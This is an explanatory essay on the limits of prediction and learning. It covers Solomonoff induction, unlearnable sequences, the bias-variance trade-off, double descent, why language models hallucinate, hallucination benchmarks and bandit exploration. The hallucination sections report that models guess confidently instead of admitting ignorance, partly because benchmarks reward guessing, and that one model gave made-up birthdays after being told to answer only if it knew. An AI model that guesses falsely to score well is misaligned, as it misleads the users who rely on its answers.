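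Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a machine from the 1970s that predicts the next bit of a sequence. After n bits, it considers roughly the first log₂ n programs on a list, waits until one of them has reproduced all the data and printed one more bit, and predicts that bit. A program that predicts wrongly no longer fits the data, so the machine never uses it again. It therefore makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. On any computable sequence, the machine always makes a prediction from some point on, and its error rate falls towards zero, although on some sequences it never stops making occasional mistakes.

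Doing the opposite of each answer can't defeat this machine, because the procedure needs an answer at every step to print the next bit, and on some inputs the machine runs forever. But its user can't tell whether an answer is coming. Any machine that always answers does no better than random guessing on at least one computable sequence.

Belot finds a related trade-off for programs that output probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Such programs can match the choices of any predictor, including those that sometimes fail to answer. But to learn more than a machine that always answers can, they must keep returning to nearly even odds on some sequences, however much data they receive.

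### Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's theory of induction, from which Lattimore and Hutter took their prior, is the best-known attempt to build a universal learner. Instead of choosing one program, it averages over all of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, starts from a simplified version. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be all the computable hypotheses, each of which gives a probability μᵢ(x) to every finite string of bits x. Each hypothesis has a positive weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

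ξ(x) = Σ w(i) × μᵢ(x)

and its probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1) / ξ(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

We can compare the mixture with its hypotheses using log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 if the predictor was certain and right, and 1 if it gave even odds. Over a string x, the losses add up to −log₂ ξ(x) for the mixture and −log₂ μᵢ(x) for hypothesis i. Because ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term w(i) × μᵢ(x), it is at least that large. The mixture's regret relative to hypothesis i, which is its total loss minus that of hypothesis i, is therefore at most −log₂ w(i).

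Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 1/1024 to the hypothesis that the sequence is 101010…. If the hypothesis is true, its loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most 10, however long the sequence runs. The mixture loses at least 1 every time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times. If weights halve with each extra bit of program length, a sequence with a 1,000-bit program allows about 1,000 such misses.

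Unlike the regret bound for Schurz's meta-induction, this one does not grow with the number of rounds, even though the pool of hypotheses is infinite. It also holds on every sequence, whether or not a program generates the sequence.

### Why no computer can run it

Putnam's argument shows that no program can compute the mixture's predictions. If one could, we could use it to generate a computable sequence in which the mixture never gave the true bit a probability above 1/2, so the mixture's loss would grow without limit. But the sequence is one of the mixture's hypotheses, so the regret bound keeps the loss below a fixed number, which is a contradiction.

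Programs that stall are again the obstacle, because no program can list exactly those hypotheses that give a probability to every string. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this problem by including the stalling programs in the mixture. The resulting probabilities may add up to less than 1, and a computer can only approximate them, using estimates that rise towards the true values. This wider class contains its own mixture, so it seems to escape the diagonal argument.

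But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and estimates of a ratio can go down as well as up. Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approach the predictions from below. If one could, we could use it to feed the predictor 1s until it gave another 1 a probability above one half, insert a 0, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each of which the predictor had given a probability below one half. That contradicts the proof that the predictor learns all computable sequences. Allowing predictors that are even further from computable doesn't help, because a version of the argument applies at each level.

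Real programs can approximate the mixture by running finitely many programs for a limited time. But each approximation is a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that it always gets wrong.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies a class of predictors that contains its own optimal member. These predictors rely on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, so nobody could build one. The paper also cites a weakness in the Solomonoff-Levin mixture, which can fail to learn a simple regularity that governs only part of the data. A version rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1 learns all computable regularities of this kind.

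The mixture's predictions also depend on the universal computer that defines program length. Suppose we alter an ordinary universal computer so that any program beginning with 0 prints a million 1s and then 0s forever, while a program beginning with 1 runs as usual without its first bit. The altered computer is still universal, but the hypothesis that the data will be a million 1s followed by 0s now has a weight of at least one half. After a million 1s, the mixture predicts a 0. Another 1 would rule out that hypothesis, and the mixture's regret bounds still hold, with slightly larger constants. These bounds limit the total loss, but they don't determine what to predict from the data at hand.

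Sterkenburg notes that any actual prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal computer. He therefore doubts that the theory can do much to explain why neural networks generalize well, though Mingard and colleagues thought the connection worth exploring. In his view, the simplicity bias they found is a particular inductive bias, and researchers still have to ask which problems it suits.

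### How complex a strong predictor has to be

No program learns every computable sequence. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that no short program can learn even all the fairly simple ones. He measured both predictors and sequences by their Kolmogorov complexity, and his bounds hold up to a constant that depends on the universal computer.

A program made of a predictor and a short instruction to flip its output can print a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is at most a constant more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

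Predictors with this much power exist. Suppose h of the programs with at most n bits keep printing forever. A predictor with h built in can run all these programs in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, ignore the rest, and predict with one that fits the data. Writing down h takes about n bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. Knowing h lets the predictor distinguish stalled programs from slow ones, and it can't learn h by watching the sequence.

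A complex predictor isn't necessarily powerful, since one with a million random bits built in might still fail on 101010…. A simple predictor can also learn some complex sequences. One that always outputs 0 learns any sequence that ends in 0s forever, however irregular its beginning. But if a predictor does learn every sequence up to complexity n, it fails only on sequences more complex than n. Raising n moves the failures to more complex sequences but never eliminates them.

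Legg also proved that in any consistent formal system that can express the claim, there is a value of n beyond which no particular predictor can be proved to learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose there were such a proof for n = 1,000,000. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then output the predictor. The program would need to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write. The predictor's complexity would then be far below the million or so bits it must have, which is a contradiction. For reasonable choices of formal system and computer, Legg puts the limit at around n = 1,000.

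The theorem concerns complete coverage, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a regret bound or checking a proof that a particular answer is correct.

Similar limits apply to the sets of hypotheses in standard learning theory. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proves that no program can decide, for every such set, whether a learner can succeed with it. He also constructs, for a given formal system, a set that is learnable exactly when the system is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. If the system is consistent, the set contains only the function that is always 0, which is trivial to learn. If the system is inconsistent, the set is too rich for any learner. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the set is learnable. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, add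 that even when some strategy is sure to make only finitely many mistakes, there may be no program that achieves this.

### Would anyone meet an unlearnable sequence?

Belot argues that failures are far more common than successes. A predictor learns only countably many sequences, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it fails on uncountably many. Among computable sequences, both groups are countable, so he compares them using a game. Two players take turns adding strings of bits to a sequence, and one wants the predictor to fail. She can always win by adding, on each turn, a bit that the predictor gets wrong, and a program can play this strategy.

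This result doesn't assume that all worlds are equally likely, so it avoids the main objection to the averaged no-free-lunch theorems. But it doesn't show what anyone should expect to encounter. By the standard of the same game, sequences with equal long-run frequencies of 0s and 1s are rare, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. The result is also the same for every predictor, good or bad.

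Legg describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with the first one that fits the bits so far. It can fail only on sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute. For the hundredth bit, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, so no process that people could simulate in practice would generate such a sequence.

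Nobody could run this predictor either. After a hundred bits, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. The predictors that people can run fail on sequences that take much less computation to produce. Legg notes that his argument still works if complexity includes computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Producing a sequence that a predictor always gets wrong therefore takes barely more computation than running the predictor. Anyone with a copy of the predictor can produce such a sequence, though there is no reason to expect one to arise in nature.

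*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the diagonal argument to language models. For any list of models that a program can generate, it defines a computable set of correct answers, and every model in the list gets infinitely many of them wrong. It concludes that models will inevitably hallucinate, or give false answers, in open-ended domains.

The proof is valid, but it chooses the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. The year two countries signed a treaty doesn't depend on what a model says, so the proof gives no reason to expect errors on such questions. Infinitely many errors can also be a negligible share of all answers. A model that is wrong only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes six mistakes in the first million. The argument matters more when someone can work out a system's prediction and then choose a different outcome, as an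 opponent in a game could if they had a copy of the system.

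## Does lowering one kind of error always raise another?

On the metal bar, the straight line had a large statistical bias and a small variance, and the neighbour rule had the reverse. For decades, textbooks treated this trade-off as general. If it always held, a more capable learner could only swap recurring errors for scattered ones. The arithmetic behind the trade-off is exact, but it is consistent with lowering both.

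### Splitting squared error into three parts

Let f be the true value at some point and g a learner's prediction there. The prediction depends on which training sample the learner happened to get, so it varies between repetitions. Call its average ḡ. A fresh measurement y equals f + e, where e is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The learner misses this measurement by

y − g = e + (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g)

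Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products average to zero, because f − ḡ is a fixed number, the other two terms each average to zero, and the noise in a fresh measurement has nothing to do with the training sample. This leaves

average of (y − g)² = σ² + (f − ḡ)² + average of (g − ḡ)²

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. No learner can reduce the noise, so only the other two are worth comparing. Here they are for the bar at 2.1 metres, with a third learner that fits a parabola to the five readings:

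| Learner | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.96 | 0.20 | 4.16 |
| Neighbour rule | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parabola | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Going from the line to the parabola or the neighbour rule lowers the bias and raises the variance, as the textbook rule predicts. Going from the neighbour rule to the parabola lowers both. The parabola has no bias because the true profile happens to be a parabola, and it has less variance than the neighbour rule because it uses all five readings. If the bar's temperature profile had a sharp kink, the parabola would be biased too.

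### How much bias is worth having?

A smaller example shows why nobody can settle the right amount of bias in advance. Someone wants to estimate an unknown number t from one observation, which equals t on average and has a variance of 1. Her estimate is c times the observation. Choosing c = 1 gives an unbiased estimate, and a smaller c shrinks the estimate towards zero. On average the estimate is ct, so its squared bias is (1 − c)²t². Its variance is c², and its expected squared error is therefore

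(1 − c)²t² + c²

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| c = 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Halving the observation halves the expected error if t is 1, but makes it two and a half times as large if t is 3. The best choice is c = t²/(1 + t²), which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, but she would have to know t already to use this formula. She can instead rely on a prior. If she expects t to be zero on average, with a variance of v, then c = v/(1 + v) gives the lowest error on average. How well this works depends on whether her expectation fits the world.

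There is an exception when she has several numbers to estimate. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that with three or more unknown means, each observed once with a variance of 1, some biased rule that shrinks the observations has a lower total expected error than the unbiased observations themselves, whatever the true means are. The version he published with Willard James in 1961 multiplies every observation by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where k is the number of means and S is the sum of the squared observations. With ten means that are all zero, it cuts the total expected error from 10 to 2. If the means are far from zero, S is large and the rule hardly shrinks the observations. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of a particular mean may get worse.

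### Simple rules and small samples

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that people often judge well because their rules of thumb are biased. Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone must say which of two German cities is larger. She checks clues one at a time, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, starting with the clue that has most often been right. She bases her answer on the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest.

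A 1999 study compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 real prediction problems. Regression did slightly better on the data that both had been fitted to, with 77 percent correct against 75, but take-the-best did better on new cases, with 71 percent against 68. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by variance. Regression has to estimate how every clue relates to every other, and when samples are small, those estimates vary widely from one sample to the next. Take-the-best ignores these relationships, which introduces a bias but leaves much less to estimate.

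The same thing happens in the shrinkage example. With n observations instead of one, the variance of their average is 1/n, and halving the average reduces the expected error only if t² is below 3/n. For t = 1, halving is better with one or two observations, equally good with three, and worse with more. With ten observations, its expected error is 0.275, compared with 0.1 for the plain average.

So simple rules succeed partly because data are scarce, and a learner with plenty of data has less reason to copy them. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and similar rules are limiting cases of regression with an infinitely strong prior. In their tests, priors of intermediate strength predicted best. A milder prior seems to provide the benefit of these rules without ignoring any information completely.

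### Networks that are too large

The neuroscientist and statistician Stuart Geman and two colleagues applied the decomposition to neural networks in 1992. According to *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), they measured bias and variance in several kinds of learner and claimed that as a network gets wider, meaning it has more units in each layer, its bias falls and its variance rises. On this view, a plot of test error against size is U-shaped, and engineers should choose a size near the bottom of the curve.

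Engineers built much larger networks anyway, and these worked well. Many of them fit their training data exactly, errors included, which was expected to make them perform badly on new cases. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues combined this finding with the U in a single curve. As a model grows, its test error first follows the U, peaks around the size at which the model can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent.

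Belkin, Daniel Hsu and Ji Xu later worked out a small case exactly, which helps to explain the peak. A learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of p independent, normally distributed features. It trains on n cases whose answers contain noise with a variance of 1. When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, it chooses the smallest set. The noise adds p/(n − p − 1) to its expected squared error if p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1. With 100 training cases, this adds about 1 for 50 features, 24 for 95, 25 for 105, 1 for 200, and 0.1 for 1,000.

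At 100 features, exactly one set of weights fits, and it may have to be extreme to reproduce the noise. With a thousand features, the learner can fit the noise through many small adjustments that hardly affect its predictions elsewhere. The preference for small weights is a soft inductive bias of the kind Wilson described. It also shrinks the learner's estimates of the true weights, so its low variance comes with some statistical bias. Whether the second descent ends below the first minimum depends on the problem.

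Test error alone can't show whether variance rises as bias falls in real neural networks, because it measures only the sum of the two. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error and bias can both fall while variance keeps rising at a slowing rate. Checking for this requires training many networks of each size and measuring bias and variance separately. *A Modern Take* found no published measurements of this kind for neural networks since 1992. Its experiments, on images of handwritten digits and several other datasets, found that both bias and variance decreased as the networks got wider. The result held for a number of training algorithms.

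The peak is less certain. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) mentions a 2023 proposal that double descent may not be inherent in deep learning. Even if that is right, it would not support the old rule that variance keeps rising with model size.

### What averaging removes

When the hundred people pooled their lines, the variance of their prediction at 2.1 metres dropped from 0.2 to 0.002, while the squared bias stayed at 3.96. The variance dropped because, if one run has variance v, the average of m independent runs has variance v/m.

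Runs are rarely independent. If each run has variance v and every pair of runs has correlation r, the variance of the average of m runs is v × (r + (1 − r)/m), which never falls below v × r. With a correlation of one half, averaging a hundred runs removes 49.5% of the variance, and averaging a million removes just under 50%. Runs of a single AI model share training data and parameters, so averaging them cancels only the randomness in how the model produces each answer.

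When the answers are choices rather than numbers, the usual substitute for averaging is a majority vote. On a yes-or-no question, voting over many independent runs raises accuracy if each run is more likely to be right than wrong, and lowers it if each run is more likely to be wrong. With 101 runs, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each run has a 60 percent chance of being correct, but only about 2 percent of the time if that chance is 40 percent.

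Two small tests of the language model DeepSeek-V3 illustrate the difference between systematic and scattered errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, never the correct 1. They also asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

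Averaging the model's answers would not help with either question, because the letter counts are all too high and the dates do not tend to centre on the correct one. But the scatter in the dates is a useful sign that the model lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that use such inconsistency to detect false answers, but these methods would miss the letter-count error if the model kept giving the same wrong number. For related reasons, researchers have begun to split the failures of AI systems into bias and variance.

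### Why a trained model guesses

A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess or say that it doesn't know. Guessing produces more right answers but also more wrong ones, so here too, reducing one kind of failure seems to increase another. Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that ordinary training pushes models towards guessing.

The 2025 paper generalizes their argument. It concerns base models, meaning language models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which they learn to match the probabilities of a large body of text. Suppose there are V true statements and E plausible false ones, and the training text contains only true ones. We can use the model to judge statements by accepting those to which it gives a probability above 1/E. To test this judge, we draw half the statements from real text and half at random from the false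 ones. The theorem relates the judge's error rate to how often the model generates falsehoods:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

To prove the bound, let a be the fraction of false statements that the judge wrongly accepts, and b the fraction of real text that it wrongly rejects, so twice its error rate is a + b. Each accepted falsehood has probability above 1/E, so the model produces accepted falsehoods at a rate of at least a. The model also gives the rejected statements a total probability of at least b − δ. At most V of these are true, each with probability at most 1/E, so the rejected falsehoods have a total probability of at least b − δ − V/E. Adding the rates for accepted and rejected falsehoods gives the bound.

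For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, no judge can do well on people who do not appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing to estimate how many such people a model will encounter. The method estimates the chance that the next item is new from the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that are large for small samples. With 10,000 examples, the corrections are so large that the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate, and with 100 million they lower the minimum to about 18 percent, provided δ is zero.

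### How far the argument reaches

The assumption that the training text has no errors makes the result stronger, since real text contains mistakes that models can copy. Other assumptions limit the result. The theorem about birthdays applies only to facts that are random and unrelated to one another, but a model can work out the answers to many questions. The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, although they expect more errors where it fails.

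The most important assumption is that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues call this calibration and argue that pretraining produces it. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor would improve the model's fit to the text. This property differs from calibration in the weather forecaster's sense. A system can correctly estimate that it has a 30 percent chance of being right about a date, report that figure and decline to name the date. It would then be calibrated in the forecaster's sense and state no falsehood. The theorem rules out a model that imitates how often people state facts, lacks the facts and still avoids error.

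Engineers can therefore avoid the bound by giving up imitation. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator. It outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. They cite related proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Post-training, in which developers adjust a base model's behaviour, moves models away from imitation, and Kalai and Vempala had already noted that it lowers hallucination rates but worsens calibration.

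Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one in ten chance of guessing any of the others correctly. A model that guesses on the other 40 scores 64 on average, while one that answers "I don't know" scores 60. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

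Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold T in each question and to deduct T/(1 − T) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then scores an average of p − (1 − p) × T/(1 − T) points by answering, which is positive exactly when p exceeds T. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so someone who is 80 percent sure should expect to lose a point by answering. Some school exams have long used penalties of this kind.

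The incentive is real, but the paper does not measure how much of the guessing it causes. New scoring rules also do not prevent confident mistakes, because a model that is wrongly 95 percent sure of an answer clears the threshold and gives that answer.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a test that separates ignorance from guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and Artificial Analysis gives each model a single attempt at 3,000 open questions. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

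incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not to half of all questions. The always-guessing model in the earlier example would have a rate of 100 percent, with 36 wrong answers out of 100.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest factual accuracy of any model.

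Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones. Together these allow a rough count of what happens in every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

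Each model in this list answers more questions than the one above it, through knowledge or guessing, and gives more wrong answers. The best model depends on how heavily wrong answers count. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, Carbon leads with a net score of 54. If each cancels more than about four, Argon is better than Carbon. A user who can easily check every answer might prefer Fable.

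The hallucination rate can also mislead when a model improves. A model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a rate of 40 percent. If a later version has 70, 15 and 15, it makes fewer mistakes, but its rate rises to 50 percent because the rate counts only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, which have fallen from 50 to 30.

These figures count against a strong version of the incentive argument, because the developers all face much the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4 percent to nearly 70 percent. The incentives have also begun to change. In its October index of overall model quality, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucinations 5 percent. With those weights, a model that knows 60 of 100 answers and abstains on the rest would raise its expected score with a first guess only if that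 guess were more than about 56 percent likely to be right. Argon had matched GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis attributed this result partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

### Moving along a curve, or moving the curve

Suppose a calibrated system faces 100 questions. It is 95 percent sure of its answers to 40 of them, 70 percent sure on 30 and 20 percent sure on the other 30. If it answers only the first group, it should get 38 right and 2 wrong. Adding the second group brings this to 59 right and 11 wrong, and answering everything gives 65 right and 35 wrong. As long as its knowledge stays the same, more right answers come with more wrong ones, and the developer or the user can only choose how confident the system must be before it answers.

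Now suppose the system learns more and is 95 percent sure of 70 answers. If it gives only those, it will get 66.5 right and 3.5 wrong on average, which is more right and fewer wrong than when it answered everything before. More data can also reduce both bias and variance in the shrinkage example. With one observation and t = 1, the best choice of c gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, whereas the plain average of ten observations has no bias and a variance of 0.1.

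This helps interpret changes between versions of a model. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a hallucination rate of 88 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy at the time. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis listed their accuracy as 56 and 55 percent, respectively. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39 in 100 to about 22, while right answers fell by one. That is a great improvement for users, but greater caution alone could explain it if only about one in 17 of the guesses that the newer model no longer made would have been right.

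Caution cannot explain the next improvement, because Gemini 4 Carbon gets more answers right than Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as far fewer wrong, with 58 right and about 5 wrong. It was also tested on a harder set of questions, since version 1.1 of the test dropped those that most models could already answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, when the test first appeared, only four of 40 models had more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13.

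The letter-counting error went away in a similar way. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and reliably finds one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the older model was poor for this task, and they don't suggest that the better method made other answers worse.

Some trade-offs remain at every level of skill. Learning cannot remove the noise term from the decomposition or recover a birthday that nobody recorded. Kalai and colleagues also describe questions whose answers no feasible computation could find, such as the content of a well-encrypted message. For these, a system can only guess or abstain unless it can collect new evidence, in which case it has to choose where to look.

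## What errors come from choosing what to observe?

Most of the learners discussed so far received data that did not depend on their decisions. A doctor choosing between two treatments, however, sees only how patients respond to the treatment she picked. Her early judgements determine what evidence she gets later, which can create systematic errors that more experience does not remove.

Researchers study this situation as the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A learner has several options, called arms, and each pays out at random with an unknown average. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's payout. It can exploit what it knows by picking the arm that looks best, or explore by picking another arm to learn more about it. Exploring may reduce the payout now, but exploiting may leave a better arm undiscovered.

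### Giving up too early

Arm A pays 0.5 in every round, and the learner knows this. Arm B pays 1 in 60 percent of rounds and 0 in the others, so it is better on average, but the learner doesn't know that. A greedy learner tries B once and tries it again only if B's average so far is at least 0.5. After at most two trials, there are three possibilities:

| Results of B | Probability | Estimate of B |
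|---|---|---|
| Failure, then no more trials | 0.40 | 0 |
| Success, then success | 0.36 | 1 |
| Success, then failure | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The learner's average estimate of B is 0.36 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.48, which is below both B's true value of 0.6 and A's 0.5. After a lucky first trial, the learner tries B again, which lowers its estimate from 1 to 0.8 on average. After an unlucky first trial, the learner doesn't try B again, although a second trial would have raised its estimate from 0 to 0.3 on average.

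More rounds make the error worse. If the learner keeps picking B for as long as B's average is at least 0.5, there is a two in three chance that it eventually abandons B for good, and the average estimate falls to about 0.31. If B paid out only 40 percent of the time, every such learner would eventually notice and switch to A. The learner can correct an overestimate of B because it keeps picking B, but once an underestimate makes it switch to A, it gets no more evidence about B.

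A hundred people who each try B up to twice and then average their estimates will get about 0.48. If they pool their results instead, they will have about 96 successes in 160 trials, which gives the correct 0.6. The average of their estimates is wrong because it gives someone who tried B once as much weight as someone who tried it twice.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average estimate of every option, including the best, is at or below the truth under two broad conditions. First, better past results from an option never make the learner less likely to pick it. Second, when the learner passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, an option's average estimate equals the truth only if the number of trials it gets doesn't depend on its results.

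This underestimation occurs alongside the winner's curse, the tendency to overrate whichever option comes out on top. The option that looks best at the end of a run has probably been lucky, but different options come out on top in different runs, and averaged over all runs, the estimate for any particular option is too low.

A learner can remove the bias by drawing two results each time, using one to guide later choices and the other only for the estimate, but this wastes half the data. Nie and colleagues also developed a correction that accounts for how the learner chose. It requires adding some randomness to the learner's choices. In a test with two options and a thousand greedy rounds, the correction reduced a bias of −0.2 to almost nothing and the average squared error to 0.4 percent of its original value. Splitting the data only reduced the squared error to 90 percent. Both methods change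 how the learner collects data, so neither is a general fix for data already gathered.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, and argue that it can explain why people and organizations appear to dislike risk and change. Anyone who repeats what has worked will tend to reject options whose first results make them look worse than they are, which creates a bias against risky and new options.

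The greedy learner can appear to prefer safe options, even though it is only trying to get the highest payout. If B paid exactly 0.6 in every round, the learner would never abandon it. When B's payout varies but still averages 0.6, the learner has a two in three chance of abandoning it.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, but also makes learners stay longer with options that really are poor. For example, a learner who waits for two results before judging B has a 16 percent chance of rejecting the good B at that point, compared with 40 percent for a learner who judges after one. But if B pays out only 40 percent of the time, waiting also lowers the chance of rejecting it, from 60 percent to 36 percent.

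The bias can appear even when learners don't completely abandon an option. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who take smaller samples of options they believe are inferior.

### How much exploration is enough?

In bandit problems, a learner can avoid getting stuck by occasionally returning to neglected arms. Its regret is the number of times it picks each inferior arm, multiplied by how much worse that arm is than the best one, and summed over the arms. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on the growth rate of expected regret.

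The limit applies to learners that do reasonably well in every world of a given class. (Always picking A is perfect if A happens to be best, but such a learner fails everywhere else.) Over a large number of rounds T, a learner of this kind must pick each inferior arm at least about

ln T / d

times on average. Here d measures how quickly results from the inferior arm show that it isn't as good as the best one. If the inferior arm succeeds with probability p and the best with probability q, then d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

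After n trials of an inferior arm, the chance that its results are still misleading is roughly e^(−nd). A permanent mistake would reduce total reward by an amount proportional to T, so the learner needs to keep that chance near 1/T. This takes about ln T / d trials, which is where the logarithm comes from.

Suppose the learner doesn't know either arm's success rate, and the true rates are 50 and 60 percent. Then d is about 0.02, so over a million rounds the learner must pick the worse arm about 680 times, which loses it about 68 payouts. Each further tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 113 picks. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the learner can never stop exploring.

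Some algorithms achieve this minimum. A common design, the upper confidence bound, picks the arm whose highest plausible value is greatest. A typical version adds a bonus of √(α ln t / n) to each arm's average, where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how many times the learner has tried that arm, and α sets how much the learner explores. An arm's bonus grows until the learner tries it again.

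### What low average regret leaves exposed

Sometimes the goal is a good final choice rather than low regret along the way. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare a trial for a severe disease with a test of cosmetic creams. In the medical trial, every patient who gets the worse treatment matters. The cosmetics company cares only about the cream it finally sells, so it wants low simple regret, which measures how far the final choice falls short of the best one.

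The two goals provably conflict. The smaller the regret a learner guarantees during the trials, the larger its simple regret must be in some cases. The 2012 survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives a lower bound of e^(−CR) on simple regret, where R is the regret during the trials and C is a constant.

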